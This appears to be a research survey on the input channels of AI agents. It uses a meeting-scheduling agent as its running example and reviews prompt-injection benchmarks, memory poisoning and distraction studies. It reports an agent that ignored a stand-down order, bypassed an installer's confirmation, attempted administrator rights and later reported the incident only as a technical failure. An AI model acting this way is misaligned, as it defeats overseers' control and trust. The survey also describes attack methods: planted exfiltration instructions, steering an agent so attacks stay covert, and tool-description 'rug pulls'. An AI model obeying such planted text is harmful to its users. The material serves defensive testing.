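|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | Developers | Every action |
| 2 | File of standing instructions | The buyer, and colleagues who share the folder | Meeting length, tone of emails |
| 3 | Description of the mail and calendar tools | Developers | How the agent calls those tools |
| 4 | Description of the search tool | Search company | How the agent calls that tool |
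| 5 | Description of the booking tool | Scheduling company | How the agent calls that tool |
| 6 | Date and time zone | The server's clock and settings | Which days count as "next week" |
| 7 | The buyer's name | The staff directory | The name on the invitation |
| 8 | Memory notes | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | Preferred times and contacts |
| 9 | The buyer's request | The buyer | The task |
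| 10 | Sender names and subject lines | Anyone who sends email | Which message the agent opens |
| 11 | Text of emails | The sender, and anyone the sender quotes | The supplier's availability, the topic of the call |
| 12 | Names of attachments | The sender | Which attachment the agent opens |
| 13 | Text of attachments | Whoever wrote the document | The agenda |
| 14 | Search results | Search company, owners of websites | Which pages the agent opens |
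| 15 | Web pages | Their owners, and visitors who can post there | The findings about the supplier |
| 16 | Calendar entries | The buyer, colleagues, and anyone who sends an invitation | Which times are free |
| 17 | Booking results | Scheduling company, the supplier | The times on offer, the confirmation |
| 18 | Error messages | Scheduling company | Whether to retry, and with which slot |
| 19 | Warning banner on outside email | The company's IT security team | Not yet decided |

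The agent has 19 channels, while the diagram showed three. People outside the company can write to 12 of the 19, directly or through the agent's memory. The total depends on how finely the tester divides the channels. In this table, a route gets its own row if it has its own set of writers or its own permitted influence. For example, an email's text and its attachment's name get separate rows because the sender chooses both, but the name should only help the agent pick a file.

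The banner in row 19 is the span with no owner. The company's mail system adds a sentence to every outside message warning staff to be careful with requests from people they don't know. The developers had never thought of it as an input. It might make the agent usefully careful about links or reluctant to invite new suppliers, which is its job, so someone has to decide which effect is acceptable.

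A tester can find the banner by sending the agent an email with known wording from an outside account and comparing the recorded context with the original. Counting tokens would not have found it, because the harness labels the whole message as the sender's text. Comparing texts this way also works for any other channel where software handles the content before it reaches the agent, such as a web page passed through a text extractor.

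Two rows of the general table have no counterpart in this run, and the list should give a reason for each, as the IEC requires when a tester leaves out an immunity test. The first reason is that the agent takes no screenshots and receives no audio. The second is that it has no direct link to other agents. The timber company may well use an agent to write its emails, but those arrive as ordinary email, which row 11 covers. If the developers later let the buyer's agent view scanned price lists as images, the first reason will no longer hold.

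### What published lists leave out

Several published lists of risks and attack routes can serve as a starting point. Their main purpose is to stop attackers, so they give less coverage to channels that no attacker controls.

The list by Allahbakhsh and colleagues comes closest to an inventory of channels. The third step in their paper on penetration testing, in which testers act as attackers, is to map the "influence surfaces" through which an attacker could affect the system's behaviour. Besides conventional targets such as databases and passwords, these surfaces include prompts, retrieved documents, emails, tickets, web pages, images, audio, sensor readings, memory entries, tool outputs and logs. They also include training examples, which the table of channels omits because training changes the model rather than its context. For each surface, the tester asks who could reach it and whether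 the route is direct or indirect.

Their list is illustrative and omits tool descriptions, file names, dates and messages from other agents. For the supplier-meeting agent, that leaves out at least rows 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12. They deliberately consider only attackers. Their running example is an assistant that sorts security alerts, and a penetration succeeds if planted text makes the assistant downgrade a serious alert. If a log file that arrived half empty caused the same downgrade, they would class it as a "non-security model failure", which may be a matter for quality assurance. This division of labour is sensible as long as the quality team has its own channel list.

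The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief is shorter on this point. It names three main attack vectors: prompt injection, memory poisoning (in which an attacker plants false or harmful content in an agent's memory), and compromise of the tools an agent relies on. It gives web pages, documents and tool outputs as examples of places where injected instructions can hide. The brief also recognises that agents can cause harm accidentally when they carry out a harmless request in a way the user didn't intend, and it calls for standard reliability tests with no adversarial input. But it doesn't list the inputs that could cause such accidents.

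OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give the ten entries:

- agent goal hijack;
- tool misuse;
- identity and privilege abuse;
- supply chain vulnerabilities;
- unexpected code execution;
- memory and context poisoning;
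- insecure communication between agents;
- cascading failures;
- exploitation of human trust in agents;
- rogue agents.

This was still the current agentic list in early December 2026, as far as OWASP's published pages show. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its separate list for language model applications in general, and that edition cross-references the agentic list.

Only three of the ten entries roughly correspond to channels: the supply chain, memory and context, and messages between agents. Most of the others describe what goes wrong after a malicious input gets in. A single planted email could hijack the agent's goal, make it misuse a tool and lead it to run harmful code, so a tester who works down the list could test the email channel three times and never test attachment names. OWASP's examples cover more channels than the headings suggest. According to Resilient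 Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, they include instructions planted in web pages, documents, calendars and messages, all of which the supplier-meeting agent reads.

OWASP also covers faults without an attacker more fully than the other two. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines a cascading failure as one that can start from either a fault or a malicious event. In its example, an agent that watches a network mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack, other agents accept the alarm, and together they shut down systems that were under no threat. Its example of a rogue agent is a coding agent at the company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. These entries describe how an error spreads or how far an agent departs from its intended behavior, but they don't identify the ordinary inputs that could trigger either failure.

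Security teams have good reason to put attackers first, because attackers deliberately look for the worst possible input. But none of the three lists would lead a tester to check the server's time zone. If someone accidentally sets it wrong, the agent could offer the timber company a call at four in the morning.

### Why a list goes out of date

By August 2026, OWASP had already needed to add a separate list for the risks of agent "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them (Ankerholz, 2026, *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*). An inventory of one agent's channels can become outdated much sooner than OWASP's lists, sometimes in the middle of a run.

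New tools are one reason a list of channels becomes incomplete. Sotiropoulos notes that agents load third-party tools, prompts and connections to other agents while running, often without strong checks. Each new tool adds at least two channels, its description and its results, and usually error messages too. If the buyer connects a travel-booking tool after the list is made, the list will be missing that tool's channels.

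Memory also changes between sessions, even if nobody touches the software. Suppose the timber company's email says that it only takes calls on Wednesdays, and the agent saves this as a note. A month later the note is in the context but the email isn't, so a recording shows only that the text came from memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source has gone. Sotiropoulos sees the industry moving towards memory as a way to adapt agents without retraining them, so the problem is likely to grow. The harness can limit the damage by saving each note with the labels of everything the agent had read before writing it.

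Finally, the person behind a channel can change while the channel looks the same. For example, a company lets its web address lapse and a stranger buys it, or a supplier's sales manager leaves and someone else takes over the mailbox. The list still includes the channel but is wrong about who can write to it.

Invariant Labs describe a version of this for tool descriptions, which they call a "rug pull". A user approves a tool while its description is harmless, and whoever runs the server later replaces the description. Some agent programs ask for approval only at installation, so the new text enters the context without further approval. If the new text concerns a different tool, as in the experiment with email, the user's log shows only calls to tools the user trusts. The two Cursor experiments used descriptions that were malicious from the start, so they show what an altered description could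 do but did not test the alteration itself. Similar attacks have happened in ordinary software, where people have uploaded packages to public collections and added harmful code later.

Invariant Labs recommends keeping each tool at a set version and storing a hash of its description, a short code computed from the text. If even one character of the text changes, the hash almost certainly changes, and the harness can refuse the tool until someone has read the new version. Ten days after the warning, the company released a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions, which it presents in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

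The channel list is a good place to keep the hashes, next to the name of whoever approved each description. The harness can then compare every run with the list and report any changed description or any span from an origin that isn't listed. Hashes work for text that should stay the same, such as tool descriptions, system prompts and configuration files, but they can't protect tool results, emails or web pages, which the agent reads for new information.

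## Instructions planted in content that agents read

An attacker could attempt indirect prompt injection through any of the 12 channels that outsiders can write to in the supplier-meeting agent's context.

### From a planted paragraph to a tool call

Suppose a dishonest supplier wants to know what the furniture company's other suppliers charge. The attack takes four steps.

1. The supplier writes to a channel. It emails the buyer a price list with an extra paragraph, which presents sending recent quotes to an outside address as a normal part of arranging a call.
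2. The agent reads the paragraph during a legitimate task. The buyer has asked for a call with this supplier, and the agent opens the price list to prepare the agenda.
3. The agent takes the paragraph as an instruction.
4. A tool call follows. The agent finds the quotes in the mailbox and emails them to the address, then books the call as the buyer asked.

The supplier doesn't need access to the agent or the buyer's computer. Comet, the browser agent that posted a user's login code on Reddit, went through the same four steps.

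An attack can fail at several points, so its success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{follow}).$$

A low attack success rate may mean that the agent resists planted instructions, that it never opened the file, or that it tried to obey but lacked the skill. Published tests differ in which of these factors they measure, which is one reason their results range from under 1% to over 80%.

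### What the first benchmarks measured

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Greshake and colleagues described the threat in 2023 and demonstrated data theft in deployed systems. Two benchmarks followed in 2024. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, each with one simulated tool call whose result contains a planted instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 followed the instruction in 24% of them. AgentDojo has the agent work through a whole task with simulated tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. It pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's.

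Researchers still use AgentDojo, but with newer models and stronger attacks. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) ran several attacks on the same 949 pairs of tasks, with the same tools. Against Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, planted text in InjecAgent's style succeeded in 3% of cases, AgentDojo's own strongest wording in 38%, and the paper's new attack in 55%. The success rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the agent, and a low rate for an old attack is little evidence that an agent will resist a new one. For the same reason, comparing InjecAgent's 24% with a later figure from a different test doesn't measure progress since 2024.

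### Forty long tasks on a working computer

INFUSE, published in October 2026, tests agents on 40 tasks such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. The agent works on an isolated computer and can run one command per turn. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 56 attacks with aims such as stealing credentials, widening access rights or installing a malicious package. They planted these attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and the output of commands. They collected 41,824 attack runs with 19 models, and 26,220 of those runs had no added defence.

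In the undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models, as judged by a language model that read the record of each run. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed credential, put the rate at 15.4%. When the two methods disagreed, usually only the language model had counted the attack as a success. The researchers inspected 50 disagreements and concluded that in such runs the agent had typically begun to act on the planted goal but had not finished.

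The judge, GPT-4o-mini, made many mistakes. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human readers saw the agent comply. A panel of three judges agreed with the humans much more closely. On a larger sample, the success rate was 17.6% by the panel's majority vote and 19.5% by the single judge. The single judge's average therefore looks about right, even though its label on any one run is unreliable.

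| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 25.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 65.0% |

Capability alone did not make a model robust. Three models in the table each completed 92.5% of the tasks without an attack, yet attacks against them succeeded 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9% of the time. Across 16 of the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was only −0.28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure isn't evidence of resistance.

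GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for ordinary prerequisites and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong. GPT-4o-mini made a similar mistake when asked to remove weak encryption from a program. The output of its first command contained a fake notice about a compulsory access review. The model read the user's cloud credentials, copied them into a project file, and then resumed work on the encryption.

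The task affected success rates as much as the model did, with rates ranging from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical writing task. Nguyen and colleagues looked closely at five tasks with high rates, and in all five the user's request directed the agent to read certain material before acting. They did not examine low-rate tasks for comparison, so this may be a coincidence. But one would expect this pattern, because an agent that must consult a file to find out what to do has to give that file a lot of influence, and an attacker who can write to the file gains that influence.

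INFUSE doesn't yet show which channels are the most dangerous. Its software labels everything the agent reads with one of 12 types, such as a file, a log or an error message, but Nguyen and colleagues report success rates by model, task and type of harm, not by channel. They have released the records of the runs, so others could calculate the rates for each channel. But each attack fits only some channels, so a difference between logs and configuration files might come from the attacks rather than the channels. A fair comparison would put the same text in each channel in turn.

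The harness also affects whether attacks succeed. The researchers repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably not due to the harness, because attacks chosen for having succeeded once tend to succeed less often when repeated. Still, a success rate measured in one harness is a poor guide to the rate in another.

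### Whether the agent reaches the text

Rashidi's May 2026 study separates the first factor in the product from the second. It uses 20 tasks that normally take three tool calls each. Rashidi made versions of each task with an instruction planted in the result of a different call, from the first to the fifth, and ran GPT-4o-mini on every version.

| Planted in the result of | Runs that got that far | Runs that followed it | Success rate |
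|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Call 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Call 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Call 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Call 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate falls by two-thirds between the first call and the second, mostly because the agent had often finished before making a second call. The share of runs that reached the call dropped from 90% to 35%. Among those runs, 12 of 18 followed the instruction at the first call and 4 of 7 at the second, which is little difference for so few runs. So the table gives little reason to think that agents become more careful as a task goes on.

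Rashidi points out that checking only the first tool result would have caught 67% of the successful attacks. That figure applies to these 20 tasks, many of which the agent could finish after one call. An agent that reads forty files before it acts would encounter most of the planted text after the first result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the instruction at any position. When the text was in the first result, however, the model answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling a tool, so it never saw the text in those runs. It called tools in the other 11 runs and ignored the instruction each time. Eleven runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. INFUSE, with 1,800 runs, reports a rate of 8.4% for the same model.

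Some tests leave out the first factor. In *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes a single decision about a computer network, with the planted text already in front of it in a ticket, an alert or a log. Half of the attacks are crude orders to ignore the rules, and the rest are plausible claims, such as that a manager has approved the change. Three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. The rate is that high partly because the models are weak and partly because every attack reaches its target.

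Wording may matter too. In another part of Rashidi's study, a plainly worded instruction succeeded in 25% of runs, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. With 20 runs for each wording, none of the differences from the original wording was statistically significant.

### Attacks that the user never sees

Most users see an agent's final reply and few of the steps behind it. Lee and colleagues therefore divide successful attacks into overt ones, which the reply reveals, and covert ones, which it does not:

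$$\text{success rate} = \text{covert rate} + \text{overt rate}.$$

Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks on four models to find out what separates overt attacks from covert ones. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent wrote its reply right after the attacker's task. In 68% of the covert cases, it went back to the user's task before replying. Their explanation is that a reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

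They tested this by adding text to existing attacks that steers the agent back to the user's request after it has carried out the attack. Without this text, one attack on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 32.1% of cases but was covert in only 2.6%, because the agent's reply almost always revealed it. With the text added, the attack succeeded in 37.5% of cases and was covert in 26.3%, so most of the successful attacks were hidden. Their own full attack was covert in 18% to 38% of attempts, depending on the model.

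All four models are well behind the current ones. Lee and colleagues also relied on a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each reply revealed the attack, though it agreed well with human readers on the cases they checked. An interface that displays every tool call gives the user another chance to notice the attack. Even so, a company can't estimate how often attacks succeed by counting complaints, and a tester has to record the agent's tool calls.

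### Planted opinions in memory

In the simplest form of memory poisoning, a page contains an instruction to save something, and the agent follows it. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), written for the ACM Web Conference, describes an attack that uses two channels and poisons memory without any such instruction in the page.

The first is a skill, written by the attacker, that the user installs to summarise social media every day. The second is a set of comments that the attacker posts under popular threads. Each comment gives an opinion, such as a preference for one brand over another, and carries a statistical pattern in its choice of synonyms. The skill looks for comments with this pattern and saves them to memory, along with a note on the decisions they are relevant to. Weeks later, when the user asks which brand to buy, the saved opinion is in the agent's context.

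Seo and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, using 7,000 comments. With six of the seven models, the agent's answers matched the planted opinion 97.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.9% when its memory was clean. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, they matched 91.0% of the time, compared with 41.8% when its memory was clean.

The attack's effect comes almost entirely from the skill's special rules for choosing and storing comments. When the researchers removed those rules, leaving an ordinary summary of the same feeds, only 3% to 22% of answers from the model DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the planted opinion, depending on the topic. On three of the four topics, that was lower than the rate with a clean memory. Strangers' comments did not take over the agent's memory by themselves, and the attack works only on someone who installs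 the attacker's skill.

That is a real limit, but people do install skills written by strangers, and neither the comments nor the skill looks suspicious on its own. A filter based on a language model flagged 7 of the 7,000 comments, but flagged all 7,000 once the researchers added an instruction to save them. Eight scanners for malicious skills passed the skill in all 20 runs. The publisher of any skill that decides what to keep therefore belongs in a channel list among the people who can write to memory.

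The agent's existing knowledge offers some protection. In another test, on conspiracy theories about historical events, a saved comment in favour of a theory produced a matching answer only 28% of the time. When the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. The buyer's agent would know almost nothing about a small timber company, so it would have little protection against a saved opinion about the company's reliability.

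### One attempt and many

AI companies report their own injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic groups its tests by kind of work (coding, computer use and browser use) and adds attacks by outside testers and a live bug bounty. Each kind of work covers several channels. A browser agent, for example, may take in page text, images and addresses, so a single rate for browser use doesn't show which channel let an attack through.

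*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's figures, gives these success rates for three models. The ranges cover two settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser use | Browser use with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8–20.0% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0–14.4% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

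The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is far too large to be chance, but the lowest rates are uncertain. The 0.7% rate is based on one success in 148, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.7%.

Newer models have not always done better than older ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 set a record on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in all three kinds of work.

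OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against both indirect attacks and direct ones, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version. Indirect attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The rates for the other two versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. These percentages come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the odds of a breach in a real company.

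All these models now have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) from November. The trend suggests the newest models resist planted instructions better than those in the table, but a tester should test the model the agent uses.

A rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

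$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.4\%$, a single attempt almost always fails, but 200 attempts give the attacker a 55% chance.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can completely change how many scenarios break under repeated attempts. A test with 250 scenarios could have a single-attempt failure rate of 0.4% in at least two ways. If every scenario has a 0.4% chance of failing on each attempt, 200 attempts at each would break about 55% of the scenarios. If one scenario always fails and the other 249 never do, 200 attempts at each would still break only that one. An owner therefore can't tell from the single-attempt rate whether the agent has one serious vulnerability or a small weakness everywhere. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than repetition alone would suggest.

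A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for coding attacks on Claude Fable 5, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that worked, the attacker succeeded about 0.8 times per scenario on average. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the model is much safer.

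When many people attack at once, they usually find an attack that works. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 public competition in which participants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios. At least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models, including leading models with defences in place.

Attackers outside such competitions can also make many attempts with little effort. They can email the buyer's agent every day, or plant text on a public web page and get an attempt each time an agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.4%, a page that 10,000 agents read would succeed about 40 times. Zscaler found live websites that use this approach, with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. The websites show that people are trying, but only the visiting agents' records of tool calls could show how many paid. In the Comet case, the discoverers documented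 every step from the comment to the stolen code, but they staged the attack themselves, so it is not evidence that real attackers have tried it.

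## Ordinary content that changes what agents do

An agent can also take unapproved actions after reading something that nobody planted. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati lab. The head of the lab wanted to discuss a software tool and sent an agent a social-media thread about it. Within twelve minutes the agent had installed 107 unapproved components, overwritten a registry and tried to run a command as the computer's administrator.

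### Twelve minutes in a university lab

The lab had six agents. The main one used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could install software, edit files and run commands without any check on what they did. Another, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

The main agent had conflicting standing instructions to ask first about anything it was uncertain of and to "be resourceful before asking". The instructions didn't specify which took priority, and no rule covered installing software.

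Six hours before the incident, the lab's head had shown both agents material about the same tool, which connects agents to Google's email, calendar and documents. The main agent recommended "immediate installation". The reviewing agent objected that nobody had looked into the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it, and the head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then sent the main agent an order to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the order, but no software enforced it.

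Then the head forwarded the thread, whose author was writing for human developers.

| Minutes after the thread arrived | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The head asks for any insights from the day. The agent replies that the lab's systems are brittle and that the tool is the solution. |
| 2–3 | The head writes "continué". The agent announces that it will install the tool "with your approval" and starts in the same turn. |
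| 3 | The installer asks for confirmation, which the agent can't give, and the attempt fails. |
| 4 | The agent adds an option that skips the confirmation. It installs 107 skills and overwrites the file that lists the lab's own skills. |
| 6 | It tries to set up a login for the tool, but the computer can't find the program. |
| 7 | It installs the program for the whole computer. |
| 9 | It tries the login again and finds that another component is missing. |
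| 10 | It tries to install that component with administrator rights, which the system refuses. |
| 12 | The head asks what it is installing and tells it to stop. It stops. |

The head, who often mixes Spanish and English, uses "continué" to mean "keep talking". The word came straight after a reply that recommended the tool, so it could also be read as a go-ahead. Even on that reading, the order to stand down still applied, and the agent didn't wait for an answer to its own request for approval. After that, it responded to each failure with another, often more powerful, command and never checked again whether it had permission.

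Finding all the damage took three days. Eighteen hours after the incident, the main agent reported to the reviewing agent that an installation had failed because of a missing component, and suggested that the lab manage such components better. It didn't mention that nobody had authorised the installation. In a routine check, the reviewing agent found and removed the program installed for the whole computer, but missed the 107 skills and the overwritten file, which no longer listed any of the lab's 17 original skills. Until a full review found those, the main agent had 107 possible new input channels that nobody had listed.

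The thread's author had reached the agent through the user's own messages, a channel that looks as if only the user writes to it.

### Ambient persuasion or unsafe engineering

Cuadros and Maiga suggest the provisional label "ambient persuasion" for cases like this, in which ordinary content precedes an action that was not requested in the content or by the user. In their interpretation, the thread led the agent to give more weight to the general instruction to be resourceful than to the specific order to stand down. They point to six features of the thread: it presented the tool as Google's, matched it to the agent's role, promised new abilities, gave installation commands ready to copy, described an excited community and made adoption seem urgent. They compiled this list after the event, and they note that most technology announcements have similar features.

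In a later structured debrief, the agent wrote that the tool's benefits had seemed great enough to cancel the order, which fits this reading. This account is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its past behaviour is newly generated text and depends on the questions it is asked. The agent had earlier described the same event as a technical failure.

A simpler explanation is unsafe engineering. The lab gave an agent broad access to a computer, conflicting instructions and no rule about installations, and it relied on a message to hold the agent back. Cuadros and Maiga accept that these conditions were probably necessary, but they doubt that access alone explains the details. They point out that the agent arranged its "insights" to lead to the tool, and that it asked for approval while already acting. But the agent had recommended immediate installation six hours earlier, so it might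 have done both when asked for insights, even without the thread.

Other details are also inconclusive. The agent had run for about two weeks with the same access and no similar incident. This is only weak evidence that access alone rarely leads to such an incident, because two weeks is short and there is no sign that the tool had come up before that day. The agent also ran commands that appeared in the thread, which might show the thread's influence, but the material from six hours earlier could have contained the same commands.

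If the agent would have installed the tool in 60% of runs with the thread and 2% without it, the thread would explain nearly all the installations. If the figure was 60% either way, the thread had no influence. A single run that ended in an installation is equally likely in both cases, and nobody has repeated that day without the thread. Both explanations could also be true, since loose controls may have made the installation possible and the thread may have triggered it. Cuadros, who built and operated the system, also took part in the incident, but the timeline rests mostly on system logs. The cause remains uncertain, and more detailed logs of the same run would not settle it.

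### Irrelevant text

Controlled experiments compare results on the same task with and without some harmless content. In an early example from 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant information to arithmetic problems made language models less accurate.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside five small open models to see how this happens. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. When the researchers put the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the score for "Berlin" fell by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If another word's score stays the same, a fall of 2.3 multiplies the odds of "Berlin" against that word by

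$$e^{-2.3} \approx 0.1.$$

The model may still answer correctly if "Berlin" was far enough ahead to begin with.

Part of the effect comes from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads shift some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence and contribute less to the correct answer. Blocking about ten heads per model (roughly 1% of heads) from reading the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

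*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that irrelevant text also makes its own words more likely to appear in the output. Irrelevant text can even improve the answer. Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of". When the prompt began with a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it favoured words related to Spanish.

These experiments measure single words from small models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Lost in the Noise*, partly on tasks that require tools. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative" (text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it). The table gives scores on tasks from a simulated retail service.

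| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8% | 56.9% | 32.2% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 26.3% |

A random document barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an unrelated chat nearly halved its score. The chat may have done more harm because it looked like part of the conversation, or because it was longer. Researchers have reported that models get worse as the context fills, a problem known as context rot, but this experiment didn't vary length separately from content.

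Lee and colleagues also report a fall of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a small model given hard negatives. They average scores using the harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one score is close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest fall on the same measure was 38%. Lee and colleagues also attribute a steep drop on BBQ, a test of social bias, to random content. According to their results table, the hard negatives caused that drop, from 94.0% to 60.5%, while a random document lowered the score only to 90.0%.

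The researchers then gave reasoning models tools such as a search system and a calculator and had them work in several steps. This raised scores when there was no irrelevant text, but when any of the three kinds was added, the agent did worse than the same model without tools. One likely reason is that a mistake in one step can affect the next search and bring in more irrelevant text. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

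### Unrelated instructions in ordinary files

Project files often contain instructions meant for someone else, such as a note asking contributors to log their sessions. An agent that follows one has done something its user didn't ask for, even if no attacker wrote the instruction.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built a test around this problem from 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They removed a necessary detail from the user's request and put it in a place the agent would normally look, such as a comment in the code. Beside it they put a harmless but unrelated directive, for example to create a marker file. A good agent uses the detail and ignores the directive, so they score each model by multiplying two rates:

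$$T = U \times R.$$

$U$ is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the detail, counting only tasks it can do when the request is complete. $R$ is how often it ignores the directive after seeing it.

| Model | Used the detail ($U$) | Ignored the directive ($R$) | Score ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| GLM-5 | 66% | 38% | 25% |
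| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the ten models tested at using the detail, but it carried out an unrelated directive in nearly three-quarters of the runs in which it saw one. Agents often finished the user's task and also did the extra work, as GPT-5 did with the planted instructions in INFUSE.

The researchers wrote the directives on purpose, which makes this a borderline case between ordinary content and planted instructions. It is still useful for channel testing because the detail and the directive are in the same place, so no label such as "trusted file" or "untrusted file" can separate them. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against prompt injection, which often failed for this reason. When the defences stopped the agent from following the directive, they often stopped it from using the detail too.

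### Clutter on the screen

Agents that work through a screen also have to deal with pop-ups, notifications and slow pages. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added 42 kinds of disturbance to 207 tasks on websites and phones. It tested Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Opus 4.8 and six other agent frameworks with GPT-5.5. Each agent tried every task three times with the disturbance and three times without, and a task counted as complete if any of the three attempts succeeded.

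Every agent completed fewer tasks with disturbances. The best agent's completion rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. There were only 35 phone tasks, and two agents that had each completed 14 of them (40.0%) completed 9 (25.7%) and 3 (8.6%) with disturbances. Disturbances that affected timing, such as an incoming call, did more harm on average than ones that changed how the screen looked.

Agents also took more unsafe actions. The share of runs with no unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's agent and from 100% to 54.3% for the weaker phone agent. This matters more for channel testing than the lower completion rates, because a pop-up that covers a button can be expected to cause some failures, but it should not lead the agent to do something unsafe. However, the 42 disturbances include deliberate tricks such as fake search bars, so the results don't show how much of the harm came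 from ordinary clutter.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much the agents' actions changed. They counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other and divided by the length of the undisturbed sequence. Even when an agent succeeded both with and without the disturbance, the average was 0.81, or about four edits for every five steps. But two undisturbed runs of the same task would also differ, and without a figure for that variation, it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.81 comes from the disturbance.

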